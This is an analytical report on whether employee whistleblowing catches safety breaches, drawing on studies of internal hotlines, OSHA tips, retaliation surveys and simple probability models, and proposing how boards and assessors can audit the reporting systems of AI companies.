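Very large rewards for whistleblowing could backfire. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises a mathematical model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it. If the reward for reporting is too high, the manager keeps the defect secret and nobody fixes it. The model has not been tested on real companies, but AI companies already restrict what staff can see for security reasons, so their managers could hide a defect without attracting much notice.

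### Do more internal reports mean more trouble?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. It found that companies with more reports went on to face fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines.

In a 2018 version of the study, when a company's use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9 per cent for lawsuits and 20.4 per cent for settlements, according to NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline vendor that supplied the data.

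The likely explanation is that managers hear about problems and fix them before anyone sues. It is also possible that well-run companies both promote their hotlines and break fewer laws. The 2018 version found that companies with weaker governance used their systems less, which fits either explanation. The study is still evidence against treating a low number of reports as a sign that a company is healthy.

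Most of these reports did not concern technical danger. About 55 per cent were about personnel matters such as harassment, 8.1 per cent about workplace safety and 0.7 per cent about accounting. An AI company's hotline could likewise receive many complaints about managers and no reports of skipped tests.

Second-hand reports were also useful, according to National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers “reflects a positive feedback culture”*. That matters at a company where an engineer may hear from a colleague that a monitor is off but doesn't have permission to check the logs.

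### Tips to a safety regulator

The evidence closest to AI safety comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. For years, OSHA issued press releases about safety violations only if the penalty was above a cutoff. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compares counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty fell below the cutoff. It uses 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023 and a database of more than a million tips.

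After a press release about one company, workers at other companies in the same industry and county sent OSHA about 15 per cent more tips, or roughly 460 extra tips across the sample over six months. OSHA carried out about 205 more inspections and found about 914 more violations, with $2.2 million in fines. The effect was strongest when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme or described a case that had begun with a tip, and it disappeared after about six months.

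Heese and Leonelli also found fewer injuries over the longer term, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the figures in their draft conflict. The draft reports a reduction of 0.48 per cent and 191 injuries avoided, but by its formula, a 0.48 per cent reduction would avoid about two injuries, and avoiding 191 would require a 48 per cent reduction. The extra tips may also not explain the whole reduction, since some companies probably improved safety because they feared bad publicity.

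Employees also report more when losing their job would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in American unemployment benefits, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which identified more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely.

### How many witnesses report, and how many suffer for it

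According to Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, nine in ten employees in a 2020 Gallup survey said they would report unethical behaviour, but only 40 per cent of employees who knew of such behaviour reported it.

Other surveys find more reporting. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* covers a 2024 survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries, and Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported* covers the survey's 753 British respondents. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American association, runs a similar survey, with results taken from its *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) and, for 2023, from Jaeger.

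| Survey | Witnesses who reported | Reporters who said they suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries, 2024 | 64% | 46% |
| Same survey, Britain only | 63% | 29% |
| Jaeger on ECI, worldwide, 2023 | Not given | 46% |
| ECI, United States, published 2018 | 69% | 44% |
| Wetherell and Pendell on Gallup data | 40% | Not given |

Roughly half of employees who witness misconduct report it, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who report say they suffered retaliation. These figures vary widely. In ECI's American surveys, the retaliation rate was 22 per cent in 2013, half the later figure. The surveys also cover all kinds of misconduct, including bullying, and usually count telling a manager as reporting, which is a much smaller step than telling an authority that one's employer released a dangerous model.

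Fear is only part of why employees stay silent. In the 16-country survey, 34 per cent cited the risk to their job, and the same share cited doubt that the organisation would act.

People who take a company to court report far more retaliation. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, 21 per cent of employee whistleblowers described no retaliation, and more than a third said the company had fired them. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 per cent of named employees had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed, but that figure is based on 17 people. Both samples contain mostly disputes that had already gone badly, because employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem had no reason to sue.

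Dey and colleagues also used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with co-workers of similar age and position. The whistleblowers' annual income was lower by up to 8.6 per cent, or about $6,500, as much as ten years later. Among 89 whose careers the researchers could trace online, the average person found work within about a year, and 52 per cent found a job at least as good as the old one. The expected reward of about $140,000 would cover the average income loss for about two decades, but most people who report a safety problem cannot expect such a reward.

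Employees rarely recover their losses by suing for retaliation. Heese and Leonelli cite an analysis of 677 retaliation complaints in which employees won 2 per cent. Some of the others may have settled, and some claims were presumably weak, but an employee can't count on winning.

### What "over 90 per cent" means

AIWI warns insiders that people who reported internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, for which Kohn, Petit and colleagues collected 102 published court and agency decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts. The employee had reported only internally in 91 per cent of the cases, only to the government in 5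 per cent, and both ways in 4 per cent.

Everyone in the sample said they had suffered retaliation, so the study can't show what share of internal reporters are punished, and the 90 per cent figure is not that share. The study also doesn't support Kohn and colleagues' conclusion that internal reporters face "higher rates of retaliation". To compare the rates, they would need to know how many people reported in each way, including those who suffered no retaliation.

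In round numbers, the sample contains 93 people who reported only internally and 5 who reported only to the government. Depending on how many people reported in total, those same cases are consistent with opposite conclusions:

| Hypothetical number of reporters | Internal retaliation rate | External retaliation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 186 internal, 50 external | 50% | 10% |
| 930 internal, 50 external | 10% | 10% |
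| 4,650 internal, 10 external | 2% | 50% |

Most employees probably tell a manager first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky. But the proportion varies. In an earlier analysis of False Claims Act lawsuits, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only half of whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the authorities.

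AIWI's warning could still be right, because a company usually knows who complained to a manager but may never learn who wrote to a regulator in confidence. Comparing retaliation rates among internal and external reporters with similar concerns would settle the matter, but nobody has published those rates for AI companies.

### The chance that at least one person speaks

Suppose *n* people know of a breach, and each reports it with probability *p* regardless of what the others do. The chance that all stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

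| People who know | *p* = 1% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 41% |
| 12 | 11% | 22% | 72% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 99% |

If each witness has only a 2 per cent chance of reporting, it takes 35 witnesses to make a report more likely than not. Halving each witness's chance to 1 per cent cuts the chance that at least one of 20 witnesses reports from 33 to 18 per cent. A company that frightens its staff can therefore hide much more, even if few of them would have spoken anyway.

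These values of *p* are only illustrations. At Gallup's reporting rate of 40 per cent, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one of five witnesses reports, but the 40 per cent includes minor complaints to a manager. *p* is presumably much lower for reporting a broken safety promise to an authority, and no study has measured it. Researchers could estimate it by anonymously surveying AI staff about whether they had known of a breach and what they did about it.

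The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. Suppose that at one company in five, each witness has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, and at the other four nobody dares to report. The average witness still has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, but the overall chance that at least one of 20 witnesses reports falls from 33 per cent to about 18 per cent (a fifth of 88 per cent). Variation of this kind always lowers the overall chance, because extra witnesses add almost nothing at companies where employees are afraid to report.

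Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, give evidence that fear can spread through a workforce. They studied Secure Communities, a programme through which local police shared fingerprints with American immigration authorities. In participating counties, workplaces with Hispanic workers sent safety regulators substantially fewer complaints and had more injuries. Grittner and Johnson think employers spent less on safety once workers were less willing to complain. At an AI company, a disputed dismissal such as those at OpenAI in October 2026 could lower *p* for a whole safety team at once.

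Colleagues may also wait for one another to report, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone gains *b* if anyone reports, but whoever reports loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If the *n* witnesses all reason alike and can't coordinate, each stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), which makes reporting and waiting equally attractive. The chance that nobody reports is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

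In a model where witnesses can't consult each other, the chance that nobody reports rises as the group grows. If reporting takes away 80 per cent of what a witness gains from the problem being reported, someone reports 36 per cent of the time with two witnesses, 24 per cent with five and 21 per cent with twenty. Real colleagues can talk, and one may agree to report if the others promise support. But a company that forbids staff to discuss their work across teams makes such agreements harder.

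### The fuel pool at Millstone

A report can also fail to change anything for years, as happened at the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at its owner, Northeast Utilities, found that the plant was breaking its safety rules when it refuelled its oldest reactor. Workers routinely moved all of the spent fuel into a storage pool well before the required 250 hours of cooling, although they were normally supposed to move only about a third of it. Eric Pooley reported in *Time* in March 1996 that this spared the company about two weeks of lost production each time.

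Galatis pressed his managers for about two years. They denied there was a problem, but the outside consultants they hired eventually agreed with him. When he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he found that its staff had known about the practice for years and had not stopped it. By the end of March 1996, all three reactors at Millstone were shut down, and the oldest never restarted.

Dyck and colleagues give the example of an employee at Northeast Utilities who came across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. But the case is in their data only because shareholders sued. A study built on shareholder lawsuits misses hazards that never affect the share price, including those that engineers fix in time and those that nobody has noticed because they haven't yet caused an accident.

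Fraud studies also focus on who revealed a secret, but at Millstone many people knew about the fuel moves because they were part of the job. The regulator knew too. In the detection model, *n* was large and somebody did report, yet the hazard remained. The chance that reporting corrects a problem is the chance of a report multiplied by the chance that someone with authority acts on it. If at least one of 20 witnesses reports a breach a third of the time and the authority acts on half of those reports, the company has to correct only one breach in six.

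### Which findings apply to AI companies

Employees come across wrongdoing in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it, and this finding is the most likely to hold at AI companies. Staff there will probably also respond to fear and to evidence that somebody will act, as workers did in the OSHA studies. Whether any effect would be the same size is less certain, for four reasons.

A large accounting fraud can involve several departments, but a skipped safety test may have only a dozen witnesses. If each witness independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 22 per cent, before allowing for fear or for witnesses who wait for a colleague to report first.

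**Equity stakes at AI companies are much larger.** Dyck and colleagues tested whether employees with stock options act like investors with money at risk by adding staff at companies where the average holding was above $6,699 to the group with a financial stake. Their results didn't change. Daniel Kokotajlo's stake in OpenAI was worth about $1.7 million, roughly 250 times that threshold. Someone with that much to lose may keep quiet to protect the share price, although someone who has already sold shares worth millions can afford to lose a job.

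Ordinary rewards would be small compared with such holdings. California's AI safety law has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent reward, which the law does not offer, would be at most $300,000 per violation. Rewards under the False Claims Act could be larger if an AI company sold a model to a government agency and lied about a safety test that the contract required. In the three settled cases under that act in Dyck and colleagues' study, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

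**Experts disagree about how dangerous AI models are.** Accountants have rules for what counts as revenue, and courts can estimate the losses from fraud, but there is no agreed measure of how much risk a missing AI safeguard adds. The fraud studies are therefore a better guide to factual reports, such as a report that the company never ran a test, than to warnings that a model is too dangerous. Lawsuits and fines would also be a poor measure of whether internal reporting works at an AI company, because a serious lapse may never lead to either.

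**The United States has no specialised AI regulator.** OSHA could turn tips into inspections because its inspectors could recognise an unsafe workplace. California's attorney general may have no such experts, while the European Commission's AI Office is closer to a specialist regulator. Expertise alone would not be enough, as Millstone's regulator showed. But any of these authorities could issue press releases like OSHA's at little expense. If a tip led to a fine, the authority could announce this without identifying the person who gave the tip. It would have to keep making such announcements, because the effect in the OSHA study lasted only about six months.

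## Checking whether a company's reporting system can be relied on

A board member who asks whether the company's reporting system works will probably get figures from the compliance team on how many reports were made, what share were anonymous, how long they took to handle and what share proved true. Regulators and outside assessors will see much the same figures. Most of them have both a reassuring and a worrying explanation, so readers need to know what else to ask for.

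### The usual measures

The largest set of benchmarks is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies about the year to June 2025. It found far fewer reports per employee than NAVEX did, and a smaller share of them proved true.

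| Measure | NAVEX, median | ASIC | How a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.22 (median) | Staff may complain about managers and never mention safety |
| Anonymous share | 55% | Over half | A low share may mean that frightened staff don't report at all |
| Time to close a case | 28 days | 49 days (average) | The company may close a case by passing it to another department |
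| Substantiation rate | 44% | 24% (average) | The company may leave difficult cases out of the calculation |

A company can more than double its reporting rate by changing what it counts. In NAVEX's data, organisations that counted only hotline and web reports had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, while those that also logged emails, letters and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36. Comparing rates between years or companies therefore requires checking which kinds of reports each rate includes.

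Safecall (2026), another hotline company, reports that 56 per cent of reports are anonymous, almost the same share as NAVEX. This share alone is weak evidence of fear, since people may withhold their names because they distrust the company or because the hotline makes it easy. A more useful measure is how often anonymous reporters come back to answer questions, which they did in 31 per cent of cases at NAVEX's median organisation. Investigators there confirmed about a third of anonymous reports and half of named ones, perhaps partly because they can't question an anonymous reporter who never returns.

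The time taken to close a case rose from 21 days to 28 in a year. NAVEX warns that some cases marked as closed on the day they arrived are still open in another department. At an AI company, a concern that Compliance passed to a research team could likewise be recorded as closed while it was still open.

The substantiation rate depends heavily on which cases are included. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if any part of it proves correct, and leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. A company that confirmed 10 reports, rejected 10 and closed 20 for lack of information would have a rate of 50 per cent, above the benchmark, although it confirmed only a quarter of the reports it received. The rate also varies by subject. It was 69 per cent for product quality and safety but only 16 per cent for retaliation. Retaliation is hard to prove, and companies may also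 be reluctant to find against their own managers.

NAVEX has no benchmark for what happened to the people who reported, which is probably what their colleagues most want to know. A company can measure this by comparing reporters' pay, performance ratings, promotions and departures after a year with those of colleagues in similar jobs. But the number of reporters will be small, so differences may be due to chance. If 30 named people reported and 10 per cent of comparable staff leave each year, about three reporters would be expected to leave, and there is a 7 per cent chance that six or more would leave by coincidence. An assessor should therefore combine several years of data and interview the people who left. The comparison has to leave out anonymous reporters, because the company can't track them without identifying them.

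### A hypothetical company of 4,000

At a hypothetical AI company with 4,000 employees, the expected number of reports a year is 40 times the rate per 100 employees.

| Benchmark | Rate per 100 | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|
| NAVEX, median of all organisations | 1.65 | 66 |
| NAVEX, middle half of all organisations | 0.71 to 4.36 | 28 to 174 |
| NAVEX, median for 2,500 to 5,999 employees | 1.01 | 40 |
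| ASIC, median of all companies | 0.22 | 9 |
| ASIC, 2,500 to 4,999 employees, with a reporting web page | 0.23 | 9 |
| ASIC, same size, without one | 0.06 | 2 |

The two sources differ partly because NAVEX leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports, while ASIC included companies that had received none. ASIC relied on what companies told it about their whistleblower channels.

Forty reports is the best starting point because the figure comes from organisations of similar size. A total of 25 or 100 would not be alarming, but two would be a reason to ask whether staff know the channel exists.

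Very few of the 40 reports would concern safety commitments. The closest NAVEX category, product quality and safety, makes up 0.69 per cent of all reports, which works out at one report every three or four years. NAVEX's data comes largely from organisations such as retailers, hospitals and banks, so an AI company should expect more, though nobody has published a figure for how many more.

### No reports about safety commitments

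If a company receives 40 reports in a year and none is about a safety commitment, it may have kept all its commitments, or employees who saw it break one may have been afraid to report it.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that a company kept its commitments when employees are more willing to report breaches. Suppose 12 people would know of a breach, and an assessor initially puts the chance that one occurred that year at 50 per cent. If each person would report a breach with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would stay silent about it is *s* = (1 − *p*)^12. After a year without reports, the chance that there was a breach is *s*/(1 + *s*). This is 44 per cent if *p* is 2 per cent, and 22 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent.

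An assessor therefore has to find out whether employees would have reported problems. Thirty of the companies in ASIC's survey had received no disclosures, including six with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC accepts that there can be innocent reasons for this, such as managers settling problems early. It still advises such companies to ask whether staff know about the programme and trust it, whether reporting is easy and safe, and whether the company records disclosures correctly.

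Three checks help to tell compliance from fear:

| Check | Suggests compliance | Suggests fear |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff survey | Staff near the safety work saw no breach and would report one | Some saw a breach and told nobody |
| Exit interviews | Leavers describe disputes that the company dealt with openly | Leavers describe breaches they had kept quiet about |
| Incidents discovered later | Nobody had noticed the problem | Several people had known for months |

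Besides asking how people feel, the survey should ask whether they saw the company violate its safety framework, whether they told anyone and, if not, why not. An outside body should run the survey and keep individual answers from the company. It should also report the results for safety staff separately, because if all 40 members of a safety team were afraid to speak up, they would lower the score of a 4,000-person company by only one percentage point.

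Exit interviews work better if an outsider conducts them after the company has settled the departing employee's final pay and shares. The interviewer should have written confirmation that the employee's confidentiality agreement allows the conversation.

Incidents that come to light later are the hardest evidence to dispute. An assessor can ask who knew about the incident, when they knew, and whether the reporting system has a record of it. For example, Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests were off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors, so an assessor could ask whether any employee noticed. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. If they did, and the warning never entered the reporting system, the system failed even if the company handled every logged case perfectly.

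A test report can reveal whether real reports are getting lost. For example, the chair of a board committee could arrange for an outsider to tell the hotline, falsely, that a certain model went into use before its tests had finished. The chair would then see whether the report arrived, how Compliance classified it and whether it would have reached the committee, and would stop the exercise before anyone questioned an engineer. The exercise can't measure how afraid employees are to report, because the person who files the test report has nothing to lose.

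### Twelve reports and none substantiated

Now suppose that 12 of the 40 reports concern safety commitments and the company substantiates none of them. If each had a 44 per cent chance of being at least partly substantiated, the chance that none of the 12 would be is about one in a thousand. At ASIC's rate of 24 per cent, it would be only 4 per cent.

Bad luck is therefore unlikely, but there are several other explanations. All 12 people may have reported the same event, in which case the company made one finding rather than 12. The commitment may be too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Staff may have misread it, perhaps because the company had changed the text, or they may have reported dangers the company had never promised to prevent. The investigators may also have demanded proof that only the company could supply, or accepted a manager's explanation without opening the test log.

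An assessor can check the company's conclusions by giving a sample of closed cases to a technical reviewer who doesn't work for the managers involved. The reviewer should see the original report and the evidence before reading the company's conclusion. If the reviewer agrees with the company, the remedy is clearer wording or better training. If the reviewer would have confirmed, for example, four of 12 reports that the company did not, the board needs new investigators.

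### Five confirmed breaches and no change in practice

In the last variant, the company confirms five reports that engineers ran models without the monitoring it had promised, but engineers keep doing so. This company looks better than the other two on the usual measures, because it has a high substantiation rate and its staff are evidently willing to speak up.

It is normal for some substantiated reports to lead to no action. Among organisations with 2,500 to 5,999 employees in NAVEX's data, about 20 per cent of substantiated cases ended with no action and about 8 per cent with a change of policy. Most of those cases concern individuals' behaviour, such as a manager being rude, which a company can deal with without changing a policy. But if several reports describe the same missing safeguard, disciplining individual engineers probably won't restore it.

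The company may have a defence if an authorised executive accepted the risk, or if the company lawfully changed the commitment after the second report. Either decision should have left a dated document. If no such document exists, the board should ask, for each confirmed breach, what the company changed, when, and who later checked that the change had worked. A sixth report of the same fault would then count against whoever signed off the repair.

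Staff who see that five colleagues were proved right but nothing was done have little reason to file the next report, so the number of reports may fall the following year. A board that looked only at the totals could mistake the drop for progress.

### What is known about AI companies

No leading AI company appears to publish figures like these. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are open about their reporting systems and publish annual statistics, but it found nothing comparable at the nine AI developers it graded.

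The index rates each developer's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. All nine scored 0 on the points that matter most to an assessor:

- regular measurement of results, including retaliation and reporters' satisfaction
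- monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation
- a secure case system with a full audit trail
- certification of the system by an independent third party

The institute gives a 0 wherever it finds no information, so some companies with a 0 may do these things privately. The scores also describe policies, and a company with a good policy can still ignore its staff.

Some scores rest on companies' own survey answers, which need checking. The survey asked whether companies protect people who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, but its note mentions only government agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said their investigators need no one's approval to open cases involving senior management or to hire outside experts. The institute still gave them only 3, 5 and 3 out of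 10, respectively, for having a provably independent person or department to receive reports.

The index also has weaknesses. It gave OpenAI a score of 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes how investigators send questions back through the hotline. AIWI had listed the same feature as a strength of OpenAI's older policy.

For reporting culture, the institute suggests that at least 70 per cent of staff should agree, in an anonymised survey, with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and that there should be no credible case of retaliation in the previous 24 months. A company with 4,000 staff could meet the survey threshold even if 1,200 of them did not agree. The institute's evidence on the nine companies includes no such survey.

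Outsiders have begun to survey AI staff directly. AIWI is running a survey it developed with Coventry University, but it will not compare or rank companies, so a board couldn't use the results to judge its own company. Companies may also resist such questions. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after a campaign asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

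### What makes a result trustworthy

The person who receives a report about a skipped test should not answer to anyone who wanted the model released. In practice, this means a board committee appoints the head of the reporting system, sets their pay and has to approve their dismissal. An outside hotline provider doesn't make the system independent if it forwards every report to the executives who wanted the release.

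The head of the system also needs to meet the committee without executives in the room, on a fixed schedule so that asking for a meeting doesn't look like a sign of trouble. The committee should see a list of all safety cases, including those that Compliance closed as business decisions, because a summary of the serious ones would depend on someone else's view of what is serious.

An auditor can only check a result if the records allow it. For each safety case, the file should contain:

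1. the original report, with the date and the commitment it concerned
2. the classification, and the name of whoever chose it
3. the evidence that the investigator opened, such as test logs or access records
4. the finding and the reasons for it
5. the repair, its date and the later check

An auditor can check a company's reporting system without knowing the names of the employees who used it. The auditor would learn more from a sample of 20 case files they chose themselves than from a year of averages.

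Comparing employees' reports with the findings of third-party evaluators gives a rough estimate of how many breaches both have missed. Suppose employees report six real breaches and evaluators, working separately, find eight, with four on both lists. Employees reported half of the breaches the evaluators found. If they also reported half of all breaches, their six reports mean there were about 12 in total. The two lists together contain ten, so about two breaches remain undiscovered.

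Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It underestimates the total number of breaches when some are easier for everybody to notice, because those tend to appear on both lists. The lists also have to be independent, so an evaluator should note which findings began with a tip from an employee. With numbers this small, the total is only a guess. But if evaluators found eight breaches and employees had reported none of them, a board could see without an estimate that the reporting system was missing breaches.

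### False alarms, candour and containment

Companies can object that a system like this invites false alarms, and some researchers who lose a scientific argument will present it as misconduct. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, over half of reports are not substantiated, and an engineer accused of hiding a risk may suffer for weeks before being cleared. But the administrative burden is modest. A company that received 12 unfounded safety reports a year and took 28 days over each would have about one open at any time.

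The scientific part of the objection is weaker if investigators settle only questions of fact and leave disputes about the quality of a test to technical reviewers, who can record the disagreement without accusing anyone. Some reports will raise both kinds of question, and someone could still use a factual complaint to delay a release they oppose. The company should investigate that complaint anyway, because it may be true whatever the person's motive.

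The worry that a reporting system will make staff less candid is harder to dismiss. Safety work depends on people sharing tentative concerns, such as that a result looks wrong or a threshold seems arbitrary. If those remarks can end up in a case file, people may stop making them, or at least stop writing them down. A company could then lose a valuable source of reports. In NAVEX's data, conversation, email and other informal routes accounted for 41 per cent of reports, and the median organisation substantiated 60 per cent of these, compared with 39 per cent for web forms and 33 per cent for hotlines. Managers may log only the informal complaints they already believe, which would inflate the 60 per cent figure. Even so, a company that improved its hotline but made staff less willing to talk openly would probably lose more than it gained.

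The company can limit the damage by telling staff that investigators will look at tests, approvals and safeguards, and will not search old chats for careless remarks. A researcher who doubted a model in March and approved it in May has done nothing wrong. But investigators sometimes need messages to find out what a manager knew, so the company can't promise that nobody will read them. It should therefore use the anonymous survey to ask whether staff have become more guarded with colleagues since the system began.

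Critics say formal channels serve mainly to contain complaints. They argue that the company learns what the employee knows and its lawyers prepare a defence, while the employee waits for an answer instead of going to a regulator. A company could run its channel this way and still score well for speed and anonymity.

Abolishing the internal reporting channel wouldn't stop a company from containing complaints, because a complaint is easier to contain if it exists only as a conversation with an executive. A dated report gives a board, a court or a regulator a record to request later. This protects against containment only if staff are free to go to an authority at any time, without waiting for the company to finish, and someone outside management can read the closed cases. An assessor can test for containment by following every safety report from the past two years and noting who stopped it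 and why. If most of them ended with the manager whose decision was in question, the company is containing complaints, as critics of internal channels warn.
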